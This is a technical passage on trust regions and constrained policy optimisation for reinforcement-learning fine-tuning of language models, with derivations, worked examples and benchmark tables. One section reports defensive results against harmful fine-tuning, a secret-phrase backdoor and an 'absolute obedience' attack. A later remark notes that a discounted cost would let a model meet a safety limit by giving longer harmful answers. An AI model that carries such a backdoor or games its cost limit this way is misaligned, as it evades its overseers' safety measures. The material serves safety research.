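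The estimate can be badly wrong in both directions. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token falls from probability 0.99 to 0.80. PPO allows this change because the ratio is 0.81, even though 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. When another token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, so PPO clips the change even though less than 1% of the probability has moved. With all other tokens treated as one group, the KL divergence is about 0.18 nats for the first change and 0.009 nats for the second.

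Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, reach the same conclusion from the quadratic approximation. A token with old probability p contributes about ½p(r − 1)² to the KL divergence. At the edge of the usual clipping range, that is 0.016 nats for p = 0.8 and 0.0002 nats for p = 0.01. Their method, RIPO, sets the width of the range to √(δ/p), so every token can contribute the same amount to the divergence. With δ = 0.02, a token at 0.8 can rise to about 0.93, compared with 0.96 under the usual range, and a token at 0.01 can rise to 0.024, compared with 0.012. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,900 maths problems, and it averaged 38.5% on seven competition benchmarks with RIPO and 28.5% with GRPO. They removed the KL penalty from every method, so none of the runs had a limit on total distance from the starting model.

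Clipping also can't bring a token's probability ratio back once it has left the allowed range. It sets the token's gradient to zero, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can push the ratio further out. In *QUATRO*, Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026) saw the effects in GSPO, a variant that clips the ratio for a whole response. When they raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, or reused each batch for up to five updates, the share of clipped samples rose sharply and performance became unstable. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* makes the related objection that ignoring outlying tokens leaves the new and old policies just as far apart as before.

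### Limits on the next-token distribution

*TROLL* replaces clipping with a projection at every token. It works as follows:

1. The current model computes its distribution over the next token, π̃, and the algorithm compares it with the stored distribution π_old from when the response was sampled.
2. If KL(π̃‖π_old) ≤ ε, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the distribution closest to π̃ that satisfies the limit. The solution is proportional to exp[(η·log π_old + log π̃)/(η + 1)], where a one-dimensional search finds the number η.
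4. The training objective uses the projected distribution, and an added penalty pulls the model's own output towards it.

For example, suppose the first token of a response either begins a refusal or doesn't. The old policy starts a refusal with probability 0.95 and the updated model with probability 0.60, so the divergence is 0.56 nats. With a limit of 0.08 nats, η is 1 and the projection gives a refusal probability of about 0.84, halfway between the original two on the log-odds scale. Unlike clipping, the projection still passes a gradient to the weights.

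Storing full distributions would take about 152,000 numbers per token for Qwen3, so the algorithm keeps only the most likely tokens. Five to ten of them usually cover 99.999% of the probability. Under moderate assumptions, the resulting error in the KL divergence is about a hundredth of the limit.

The experiments used maths and programming problems with automatically checkable answers. On held-out problems from DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 maths questions, Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO had a success rate of 69.1% with the projection and 64.0% with clipping. With GSPO, the success rate was 70.6% with the projection and fell to zero with clipping. On programming problems, Qwen3 models of several sizes scored 7 to 18 percentage points higher with the projection than with clipping. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with PPO did slightly better on the training problems with clipping, at 44.4%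 against 43.1%.

The limit holds exactly for the projected distribution, but the deployed model uses the unprojected one. The penalty in step 4 helps reduce the difference between the two but doesn't guarantee that they match.

Qi and colleagues make a smaller change to PPO. Their method, DPPO, ignores a token when the update would push its probability further from the old value and the divergence D between the old and new next-token distributions already exceeds δ. To save memory, they usually estimate D from the sampled token alone, for example as |μ(y_t) − π(y_t)|. This estimate can't exceed the true total variation distance, but it can be much smaller. If the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.5 while the remaining 0.5 moves from one alternative to another, the estimate is zero and the true distance is 0.5. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well in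 their tests.

Qi and colleagues tested whether a trust region matters when learning rates are very low by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve. A stable algorithm should approach 100% on these. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, while DPPO, which uses one, came close to a perfect score. The researchers then added one rule to an unstable method: ignore a token in a bad response once its probability has fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although such tokens made up no more than 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to stabilise it.

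The centre of the trust region also affected stability. The software that generates responses and the software that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. DPPO was stable when it measured divergence from the probabilities at generation time, but collapsed when it used probabilities that the training software had recomputed.

In larger runs on about 13,000 maths problems, with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO was more stable than GRPO and scored higher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. It also raised a learned reward faster than GRPO on two open-ended chat datasets. None of these experiments measured refusals, so they are evidence that divergence limits keep training stable, but not that the limits keep a model safe.

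### Limits on whole responses and prompts

A small shift at every token can still be a large shift over a response. For a response of up to T tokens, Qi and colleagues prove that

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 2ξT(T − 1)·D_max²

where ξ is the largest absolute reward and D_max is the largest total variation distance at any token in any context. If the right-hand side is positive, the update is certain to improve the expected reward. With T = 500, ξ = 1 and D_max = 0.01, however, the subtracted term is about 50, while a reward between 0 and 1 can't improve by more than 1. To bring the term down to 0.05, D_max would have to be about 0.0003.

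They also prove a bound that subtracts 4ξD̄ instead, where D̄ is the expected sum of the distances over a response, and call it tighter for long responses. This bound can limit how much the reward falls, but it cannot certify an improvement. Their formula for total variation implies that the surrogate L is at most 2ξD̄, so the bound is never above zero.

*Trust Region Masking* derives tighter error bounds, but they remain too loose at realistic lengths. For a reward of at most 1, a length of 4,096 tokens and a maximum divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound is 1,677. The best new bound is 8.2, or 4.1 if total variation is also known. The method discards a whole response if any token exceeds the divergence limit. This check covers only the contexts in the sampled responses, but the bounds require the maximum divergence over every context the model could meet.

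Other methods differ in how they apply the limit across a response. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights the limit by token position, because a change to an early token affects everything after it. It also adds a cumulative limit for the response so far. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) discards a response if its average estimated KL divergence per token is too high. An earlier version required the average ratio to stay between 0.999 and 1.001, which rejected up to 99% of the data before training collapsed.

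Lee and colleagues set the limit separately for each prompt x:

maximise E_{y∼π}[R(x,y)] subject to KL(π(·|x)‖π_old(·|x)) ≤ δ

The best policy multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(R(x,y)/λ_x), where λ_x is the Lagrange multiplier for prompt x, and rescales so the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm finds λ_x by minimising λ(δ + log E[exp(R/λ)]) over λ > 0, estimating the average from eight sampled responses. Suppose half the responses to a maths problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The best policy within the limit δ is then correct 72% of the time for δ = 0.1, 57% for δ = 0.01 and 52% for δ = 0.001.

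The algorithm then trains the model towards this target. It raises a sampled response's probability when it is below the target value and lowers it when it is above, and this correction continues however far the probability has moved. In a test with δ = 0.1 and two updates per batch, removing the correction made the reward collapse and the KL divergence spike. However, the limit δ applies to the target, which the trained model only approximates.

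The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over six maths benchmarks. The middle columns give the share of problems the model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts. Entropy measures how varied the model's output is.

| Method | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.7% | 64.4% | not reported |
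| GSPO | 32.2% | 60.9% | 0.05 |
| QUATRO, δ = 0.1 | 32.6% | 63.7% | 0.14 |
| QUATRO, δ = 0.01 | 31.0% | 65.8% | 0.20 |
| QUATRO, δ = 0.001 | 29.7% | 68.7% | 0.23 |

A tighter region preserved more variety but lowered the success rate on a single attempt. No setting was best on both measures, and Lee and colleagues leave the choice of δ to the developer.

### A price or a limit

The methods above limit the distance from a recent policy. To keep the model near a fixed reference, developers usually add the penalty β·KL(π‖π_ref) from the standard problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common implementation, which subtracts about β·(log π(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t)) at each sampled token and adds the reward at the end of the response.

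Under a penalty with a fixed coefficient β, the policy moves further from the reference model when reward differences grow, whereas a constraint limits the divergence directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the best policy under a penalty has probabilities proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), which shifts the reference towards high-reward responses. Suppose the reference gives equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the trained policy chooses the better one 73% of the time, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. If a new reward model ranks the responses the same way but gives scores three times as far apart, the policy chooses the better one 95% of the time and the divergence rises to 0.50 nats. A constraint of 0.11 nats would keep the policy at 73% in both cases, which is equivalent to tripling β for the new reward model.

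*Learning to Stay Safe* varies the price with the estimated risk of the training data. Its loss combines ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty:

(1 − β_t)·(loss on the training answers) + β_t·KL(π‖π_ref), where β_t = β_min + (β_max − β_min)·s_t

The risk score s_t runs from 0 to 1. It comes either from a separate language model that judges the responses or from a simple classifier that predicts harm from the model's internal activations before the model has written anything. If β_min were 0.1 and β_max 0.9, the weight on divergence, relative to the weight on the training answers, would be 81 times as high for the riskiest batch as for the safest. Risky batches have a smaller budget only in the sense that divergence is penalized more heavily, since no limit in nats is set in advance.

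The training data in the main experiment was 300 harmful requests with harmful answers, repeated 20 times. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after training.

| Model | Before training | No regularisation | Fixed regularisation | Risk-dependent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
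| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

Fixed regularisation provided most of the protection, cutting the average attack success rate from about 97% to 8.8%. The risk-dependent penalty cut it to 5.4%. Adapting to risk helped much more against a backdoor attack, in which the training data taught the model to answer harmful requests that contained a secret phrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, the phrase worked 92% of the time without regularisation, 21% with the fixed version and 4% with the risk-dependent one. Against another attack, which trained models to see themselves as absolutely obedient, the fixed version did better on Llama-3.2-3B, with a success rate of 1.0% compared with 3.5% for the risk-dependent one.

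### How small steps add up

As the earlier bell-curve example showed, small steps in one direction take a policy much further than steps at right angles to each other. The same reasoning applies to a language model's weights. If H stays roughly constant, the divergence after K steps is

KL ≈ ½(s_1 + … + s_K)ᵀH(s_1 + … + s_K)

Expanding this gives the sum of the divergences of the individual steps, plus a term s_iᵀHs_j for every pair of steps. For 1,000 updates of 0.001 nats each, the total is about 1 nat if the steps are orthogonal as measured by H, and about 1,000 nats if they all point the same way. The approximation breaks down long before 1,000 nats, so the second figure isn't a forecast. But even a slight common drift, with a cosine of only 0.01 between every two steps, raises the total from about 1 nat to about 11.

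These figures assume that the limit of 0.001 nats applies to each response. If it applies to each token instead, the figures are 500 times larger for a 500-token response.

The developer could instead choose δ for the worst case. A total budget of 0.5 nats over 1,000 updates would then require δ = 0.5/1,000², or 0.0000005 nats per update. If the steps were orthogonal, the model would use only a thousandth of its budget, so training would achieve very little.

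Growing divergence from the original model doesn't imply that the model is learning anything useful. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions with final answers but no reasoning. The divergence rose throughout training, but average reasoning performance fell at first and never rose substantially above its starting level.

### Setting a divergence budget

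A trust region on each update therefore doesn't usefully limit the total divergence from the reference model by itself, so the developer has to measure that divergence and act on it. The simplest way is to stop training before the divergence exceeds a set budget and keep the last checkpoint within the budget. To estimate the divergence, the developer samples responses from the trained model at regular intervals, computes log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) for each and averages the results.

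The average is an estimate. Near 0.5 nats, the individual values typically have a standard deviation of about 1, so 1,000 responses give a margin of error of about 0.06 nats. With a budget of 0.50, the developer should stop at a measured 0.44. The choice of prompts also matters, because an average can hide a large change in a rare situation. *Trust Region Masking* proves that if the policies differ by 1 nat in a context that occurs with probability p, and nowhere else, the average divergence is only p nats. A developer who cares about harmful requests should measure the divergence on those requests separately.

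Stopping early can sacrifice reward, since some of the allowed drift may have gone to changes that didn't help. Yuan and colleagues instead minimise the training loss subject to the constraint E[KL(π_ref‖π)] ≤ δ. Near the reference model, the best direction is again H⁻¹ times the gradient, with a minus sign because the loss should fall, but H is now that of the reference model and stays fixed throughout. Their own training method selects which layers to update and measures the resulting drift, so it doesn't enforce the limit directly.

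One way to enforce the limit is to adjust β during training. *ARES* (2025), a method for controlling how long a model reasons, keeps a moving average of the KL divergence and treats β as a Lagrange multiplier on the budget. The divergence can still exceed the budget before β has adjusted enough, so the final model's KL divergence still has to be measured. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a slower version of the same idea, choosing β so that training ends at an acceptable KL divergence.

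When a training run is meant to make the model safer, a larger divergence budget can be safer than a smaller one, because staying close to the reference model also preserves its faults. In *Robust Policy Optimization*, divergence during safety training had to stay below a threshold to preserve helpfulness. Within that range, models that had moved further from the reference scored higher on safety after later fine-tuning.

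## Solving for reward and safety in one update

A trust region limits how far an update moves the model, but the update can still make harmful answers more likely. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, adds a safety limit to the trust-region problem and finds the best step that satisfies both. CPO is a general method for constrained reinforcement learning, and the experimental evidence comes from simulated robots and other control tasks, but the mathematics also applies to language models.

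### Deriving the joint step

Each CPO update combines the linearised constraint with the quadratic trust region:

maximise gᵀs subject to c + aᵀs ≤ 0 and ½sᵀHs ≤ δ

As before, s is the change in the weights, g is the gradient of the surrogate reward and H is the Fisher information matrix. The vector a is the gradient of the expected cost (b in the earlier formula), and c is now a single number, the current expected cost minus its limit. For the developer who allows a 10% failure rate, c is −0.05 when the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and +0.03 when it refuses 87%.

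To solve the problem, give each constraint a multiplier and form the Lagrangian

gᵀs − ν(c + aᵀs) − λ(½sᵀHs − δ)

At the best step the derivative with respect to s is zero, so g − νa = λHs, which gives

s = H⁻¹(g − νa)/λ

Here ν is the weight on the cost, and λ is the multiplier on the trust-region constraint. The update is an ordinary trust-region step for a combined objective, reward minus ν times cost. Relaxing the cost limit by a small amount raises the best predicted reward by about ν times that amount, and enlarging δ by a small amount raises it by about λ times that amount.

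To find the multipliers, the algorithm computes three numbers, q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹a and t = aᵀH⁻¹a. Then:

1. If c > 0 and c² > 2δt, the model exceeds the limit by more than any step in the trust region can correct. The algorithm takes a recovery step, described below.
2. Otherwise, it tries the reward step alone, with ν = 0 and λ = √(q/2δ). If c + r/λ ≤ 0, this step satisfies the cost limit and the algorithm keeps it.
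3. If not, the best step lies exactly on both limits, which gives λ = √((q − r²/t)/(2δ − c²/t)) and ν = (r + λc)/t.

The closed-form solution in Achiam and colleagues' appendix is for a trust region written without the ½, so anyone applying it to the problem above has to replace δ with 2δ in the formula.

Adding constraints makes solving for the multipliers only slightly harder. A developer with one limit on harmful help and another on over-refusal would solve for three multipliers, however many weights the model has. CPO also computes the multipliers again at every update, whereas training with an adjustable penalty carries the penalty coefficient over from one update to the next.

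### A two-weight example

Take a model with only two weights, where g = (3, 4), a = (0, 1), H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.5. The trust region is then a circle of radius 1, and only the second weight affects the cost. The model's cost is 0.2 below the limit, so c = −0.2.

The reward step alone would be (0.6, 0.8), with a predicted gain of 5, but it would raise the cost by 0.8 and exceed the limit by 0.6. With q = 25, r = 4 and t = 1, the third case gives λ = √(9/0.96) ≈ 3.06 and ν = 4 − 0.2 × 3.06 ≈ 3.39. The joint step is (3, 0.61)/3.06 ≈ (0.98, 0.20), with a predicted gain of 3.74. It raises the cost by the 0.2 that the limit allows and uses the rest of its length to change the weight that doesn't affect the cost. A projected update, which moves the reward step to the nearest safe point, would give (0.6, 0.2) and a predicted gain of 2.6. Raising the cost limit by 0.01 would increase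 the joint step's predicted gain by about 0.034, which is ν times the change in the limit.

Now suppose the model is 1.5 above its limit, so c = +1.5. No step in the circle can lower the cost by more than 1, so no step is feasible. CPO then ignores the reward and lowers the predicted cost as far as it can:

s = −√(2δ/t) · H⁻¹a

In the example, this recovery step is (0, −1). It leaves the cost 0.5 above the limit and reduces the predicted reward by 4. If the gradients stay the same, the next update is feasible again. Its best step is about (0.87, −0.50), which brings the cost exactly to the limit and recovers 0.60 of the 4 units of lost reward.

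Recovery may take several updates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, one update can change the predicted failure rate p by at most √(2δ·p(1 − p)), provided the trust region covers the same harmful prompts. With δ = 0.001 nats per response and a failure rate of 13%, the most it can change is 1.5 percentage points. This limit shrinks as p falls, so a model that refuses 87% of harmful requests would need at least three updates to get back to 90%.

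The proposed step is optimal only for the approximate problem, so CPO finishes with a line search. It calculates the surrogate cost and the KL divergence at the proposed weights, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. This corrects for errors from the linear and quadratic approximations, but not for sampling errors, because the check reuses the responses that produced the gradients. The line search is also less useful when the model already exceeds its cost limit, since a shorter step keeps the weights closer to the current ones, which violate that limit.

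### The bounds on each update

Achiam and colleagues prove one bound on the loss of reward and another on the constraint violation:

J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k) − √(2δ)·γ·ε_r/(1 − γ)²

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_c/(1 − γ)²

J and J_c are the expected total reward and cost of an episode, and γ is a discount factor below 1, so a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. ε_c is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage, calculated using the old policy's values. ε_r is the same quantity for the reward.

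The error terms arise because CPO estimates the new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited, but a robot that acts differently also reaches different states. The bound covers the worst possible mismatch between the two sets of states.

Both bounds assume that CPO solves the surrogate problem exactly, using true averages. The cost bound also assumes that a feasible step exists. Neither bound applies to the linearised, sampled update that the algorithm computes.

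The bounds are also very loose. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, which makes the permitted excess about 5,600 times ε_c. Even if ε_c were only 0.01, the bound would allow an excess of 56, while the cost limits in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. They also derived a stricter update, which penalises the square root of the KL divergence and guarantees that the reward doesn't decrease and the constraint is satisfied. They didn't use it because its steps can be too small when γ is close to 1.

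### Tokens or whole responses as actions

The obvious way to apply CPO to a language model is to treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The usual objective, as Qi and colleagues write it, is the expected undiscounted reward of the finished response, so γ = 1. The denominator (1 − γ)² in CPO's bounds is then zero, so the bounds no longer limit anything.

Choosing γ below 1 makes the bounds finite but changes what the developer is limiting. If the cost arrives at the last token and γ = 0.995, a harmful 500-token answer counts as about 0.08 of a failure, and a harmful 20-token answer as about 0.9. The model could satisfy the limit by giving longer harmful answers. Bounds for finite, undiscounted responses avoid this problem, but those in the previous section were too loose at realistic lengths.

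Treating the whole response as a single action removes the error term altogether. The only state is the prompt, and the model's answers don't affect which prompts arrive. Define the cost advantage as A_c(x,y) = c(x,y) − E_{π_k}[c|x], the cost of a response minus the current policy's average cost on that prompt. CPO's surrogate for the expected cost C(π) is then

C(π_k) + E_x[ Σ_y π(y|x)·A_c(x,y) ]

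The probabilities π(y|x) sum to one, so the second term equals C(π) − C(π_k). The surrogate therefore equals C(π) exactly, however far π is from π_k. The discounted bound gives the same result, because a one-step episode corresponds to γ = 0, which makes the error term zero.

The joint problem also has an exact solution in terms of probabilities. If the trust region limits KL(π‖π_k), the best policy is proportional to π_k(y|x)·exp((r(x,y) − ν·c(x,y))/λ). Lee and colleagues derive the same form for their trust region on whole responses, but without the ν·c term because they have no cost constraint.

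If the scorer is accurate, the remaining errors come from linearisation and sampling. A small trust region keeps the linearisation error small. In the earlier log-odds example, where the model refuses with probability 0.95, the largest step allowed by δ = 0.001 has a predicted failure rate of 5.97% and a true rate of 6.07%.

Sampling errors are harder to remove. If the true failure rate is 10%, the rate measured on 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. With δ = 0.001, one update can change the predicted rate by at most 1.3 points. When the true rate is close to the limit, the measured rate that CPO uses will therefore often be on the wrong side of it. The developer can measure the rate on more responses (10,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.3 points) or enforce a stricter limit, such as 8% instead of 10%.

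### Evidence from control tasks

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In one, a simulated robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe zone. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The robots were a simple point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The policies were small networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. The comparison method adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training and often overcorrected or undercorrected before settling. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot within the limit but could reduce its reward substantially. Results with fixed penalties depended heavily on the size of the penalty. On the ant's circle task, a penalty of 1 led to very large costs, while with a penalty of 5 the ant never learned to earn any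 reward.

In most of these experiments, Achiam and colleagues made the cost that CPO limited deliberately pessimistic. They used a second network to estimate the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and added that estimate to the cost. This safety margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Without it, CPO still came close to satisfying the constraint, but not as close.

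Later results were much less favourable. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with multiplier methods on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and safety costs. Three kinds of robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the layout changed every episode. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe interactions per 1,000-step episode. The table shows averages over 18 environments, scaled so that PPO without a safety constraint scores 1 on each measure.

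| Method | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The multiplier methods stayed close to the limit far more consistently than CPO, but they earned much less reward. Ray and colleagues infer that approximation errors stopped CPO from satisfying the constraints, and they say this contradicts the 2017 result. On the hardest robot, which had four legs, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. The multiplier methods stayed near the limit there but earned almost no reward, so no method learned to walk both safely and usefully.

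The comparison has weaknesses. Each experiment used only three random seeds, and Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand. They also left out the failure predictor that had given CPO its safety margin in 2017. Still, Achiam co-wrote both papers, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the results.

The results are only indirect evidence about language models. Treating a response as one action removes the mismatch between old and new states, which may have caused some of CPO's errors in Safety Gym. But sampling noise remains, and a language model has far more weights than these robot controllers.

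### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) attributes CPO's constraint violations partly to noisy cost estimates and partly to how late the constraint takes effect. When the policy is well below the limit, CPO takes the same step as an unconstrained method. It changes direction only when a single update could reach the limit, and by then a small error can push the policy past it.

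Their method, C-TRPO, builds the cost limit into the measure of distance. It replaces the KL divergence in the trust region with

KL + β·D_φ

where β sets the strength of the safety term. D_φ penalises changes in cost more heavily as the remaining margin shrinks, and it is infinite for any policy beyond the limit. Every policy in the trust region is therefore safe. If C-TRPO could calculate the costs exactly and started from a safe policy, it would never violate the constraint.

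C-TRPO approximates the new trust region by adding a term to the Fisher matrix H. In the version used in the experiments, the matrix becomes H + (β/m)·aaᵀ, where m is the margin below the cost limit. In the two-weight example, m = 0.2 and β = 1, so the new matrix has 1 and 6 on its diagonal. The proposed step is about (0.88, 0.20), with a predicted gain of 3.42. The exact new divergence for this step is about 0.58, above the limit of 0.5, so the line search shortens the step by at least 6%. This reduces the gain to at most about 3.2, compared with 3.74 for CPO, but the step stays below the cost limit.

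The calculation depends on estimates of the margin and of the change in cost, so the policy can still leave the safe set in practice. The algorithm then lowers the cost without regard to reward, as CPO does, but continues until the cost falls to 80% of the limit. This extra margin keeps the policy from immediately crossing the limit again.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark suite, with five seeds per task. C-TRPO earned about as much reward as the leading methods. On average, it also finished within the limit, which CPO did not. Over all of training, C-TRPO exceeded the limit by less than the other high-reward methods did. TRPO with a multiplier also finished within the limit but exceeded it more during training than C-TRPO did.

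The improvement did not come only from the longer recovery. Milosevic and colleagues gave CPO the same recovery rule and removed it from C-TRPO, and C-TRPO still had fewer violations. However, when they added noise to C-TRPO's cost estimates on one task, violations during training increased with the noise. C-TRPO would therefore need accurate cost estimates in language-model training too.

Milosevic and colleagues also prove that an idealised version with infinitely small steps stays safe and converges to the best safe policy. The proof assumes exact gradients and a model flexible enough to represent every possible policy. For finite steps, they give a bound like CPO's, with a smaller error term but the same dependence on γ.

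### Limiting the chance of a high cost

CPO limits an average, so it can prefer a policy with a low average cost and occasional disasters. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, keep CPO's joint update but limit the probability that an episode's total cost Z reaches a threshold ρ:

P(Z ≥ ρ) ≤ α

This is a value-at-risk constraint. The probability is difficult to differentiate, so they replace it with a stricter condition on the mean μ and the variance σ² of the cost:

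(1/α − 1)·σ² ≤ (ρ − μ)², with μ < ρ

The one-sided Chebyshev inequality guarantees that any policy satisfying this condition also satisfies the original constraint, whatever the distribution of costs. This generality makes the condition conservative. For α = 0.05, the mean has to be at least 4.4 standard deviations below the threshold, while 1.6 would be enough if the costs were normally distributed. If the mean is above the threshold, the algorithm first uses ordinary CPO to bring it down.

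In one experiment, an agent could cross a small grid through deep snow or over ice. Each snow tile had a cost of 2. Each ice tile had a cost of 0.5 and a 10% chance of a slip that added 10, so its average cost was 1.5. The agent trained with CPO learned to take the ice, which was correct for a limit on the average cost. The agent trained with the value-at-risk version, which required the 95th percentile of the total cost to stay below 15, learned to take the snow.

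In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to keep the chance of draining its battery below 10%. When the battery was large enough for training to begin in the safe region, the value-at-risk version never drained it during training. CPO received a cost only when the battery ran out, so it had to drain the battery to learn the limit. Tangri and Calliess also prove a worst-case bound on violations of the stricter condition, but like CPO's bound, it has (1 − γ)² in the denominator.

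The new constraint wouldn't help limit a refusal rate. If each response has a cost of 0 or 1 and the model fails with probability p, then μ = p and σ² = p(1 − p). With a threshold of 1, the condition simplifies to p ≤ α, the limit ordinary CPO already enforces. The method is only useful for a graded cost, where a few responses can be much worse than the rest.

### Obstacles at language-model scale

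No one appears to have published a full CPO run on a large language model, although a less well-known experiment may exist. Lee et al. and *TROLL* solve trust-region problems for language models, but without a safety constraint.

Computation is one obstacle. CPO finds H⁻¹g and H⁻¹a by the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with a vector, so CPO never has to store H or invert it directly. According to *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), each iteration takes about as much computation as a backward pass, which computes a gradient. Ten iterations for each vector would add the equivalent of 20 backward passes to every update. Estimating H from only part of the batch would take less computation but be less accurate.

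Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) argue in *CSPO* that CPO and C-TRPO require too much computation even for robotics. They instead use a multiplier method with an extra correction for constraint violations.

Memory is another problem. The conjugate gradient method keeps five vectors, each with one number per trainable weight. For a model with 8 billion trainable weights and four bytes per number, the vectors take 160 GB, in addition to the model itself and any reward, cost and reference models. Training only a small adapter with 20 million weights would reduce the vectors to 0.4 GB, but each product with H would still require a pass through the whole model.

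Estimating the cost gradient may be the most serious difficulty, because a model that is already fairly safe rarely fails. With a failure rate of 1%, a batch of 1,000 responses to harmful prompts contains about ten failures, from which the algorithm has to estimate how every weight affects safety. The joint step then tends to move in directions that seem to raise reward without raising cost, including some that only look safe because of sampling noise.

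Errors in the size of the gradient also matter. On their more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues found that one way of estimating cost advantages greatly overstated the gradient's size and led CPO to take unsafe steps. In the two-weight example, suppose the model is 0.8 above its limit and the algorithm estimates a as (0, 2) instead of (0, 1). It then lowers the second weight by only 0.4, which would reach the limit if the estimate were correct but actually removes only half of the violation.

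Replacing H with the identity matrix would make the joint update require less computation. The multipliers would then depend only on gᵀg, gᵀa and aᵀa, and the main extra computation would be one more backward pass to compute a. However, the trust region would limit the distance between the old and new weights instead of the KL divergence, and weight changes of the same length can have very different effects on the model's responses.

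## Improving reward first, then projecting onto the constraint

A projected update splits the joint problem into two easier ones, a reward step and a safety correction. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) developed this method, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO), as an alternative to CPO. Most projection methods for language models use a simpler version of the same idea.

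### The two steps of PCPO

PCPO uses the same quantities as CPO: the reward gradient g, the cost gradient a, the Fisher matrix H, the trust-region size δ, and c, the current expected cost minus its limit.

1. The reward step is the ordinary trust-region step, s_R = √(2δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g)) · H⁻¹g.
2. The projection finds the step s that minimises ½(s − s_R)ᵀL(s − s_R) subject to c + aᵀs ≤ 0.

The matrix L determines what "nearest" means. With L = H, the projection minimises the approximate KL divergence from the policy that the reward step produced. With L equal to the identity matrix, it minimises the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the weights. In both cases the solution is

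s = s_R − max(0, (c + aᵀs_R)/(aᵀL⁻¹a)) · L⁻¹a

The quantity c + aᵀs_R is the predicted excess over the cost limit after the reward step. If it is zero or negative, PCPO keeps the reward step. Otherwise it subtracts just enough of L⁻¹a to bring the predicted cost down to the limit.

When there are several limits, such as one on harmful help and one on over-refusal, PCPO projects onto each in turn and repeats the cycle. This leads to a point that satisfies all the linearised limits, if one exists, but that point is not always the nearest one.

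PCPO needs no penalty weight, and it also omits CPO's line search. That saves computation but leaves errors from the approximations uncorrected.

### Projected and joint updates compared

The table compares the two methods from three starting points in the previous section's two-weight example, where g = (3, 4), a = (0, 1), H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.5. The reward step is (0.6, 0.8) from all three.

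| Starting cost | Method | Step | Change in predicted reward | Predicted cost afterwards | ½sᵀHs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 below the limit | Joint | (0.98, 0.20) | +3.74 | at the limit | 0.50 |
| | Projected | (0.6, 0.2) | +2.6 | at the limit | 0.20 |
| At the limit | Joint | (1, 0) | +3 | at the limit | 0.50 |
| | Projected | (0.6, 0) | +1.8 | at the limit | 0.18 |
| 1.5 above the limit | CPO's recovery step | (0, −1) | −4 | 0.5 above | 0.50 |
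| | Projected | (0.6, −1.5) | −4.2 | at the limit | 1.305 |

From a feasible start, the projected step leaves part of the trust region unused. The reward step mostly changes the second weight, which also raises the cost, and the projection then reverses most of that change. The joint update instead uses that part of the trust region to move the first weight further.

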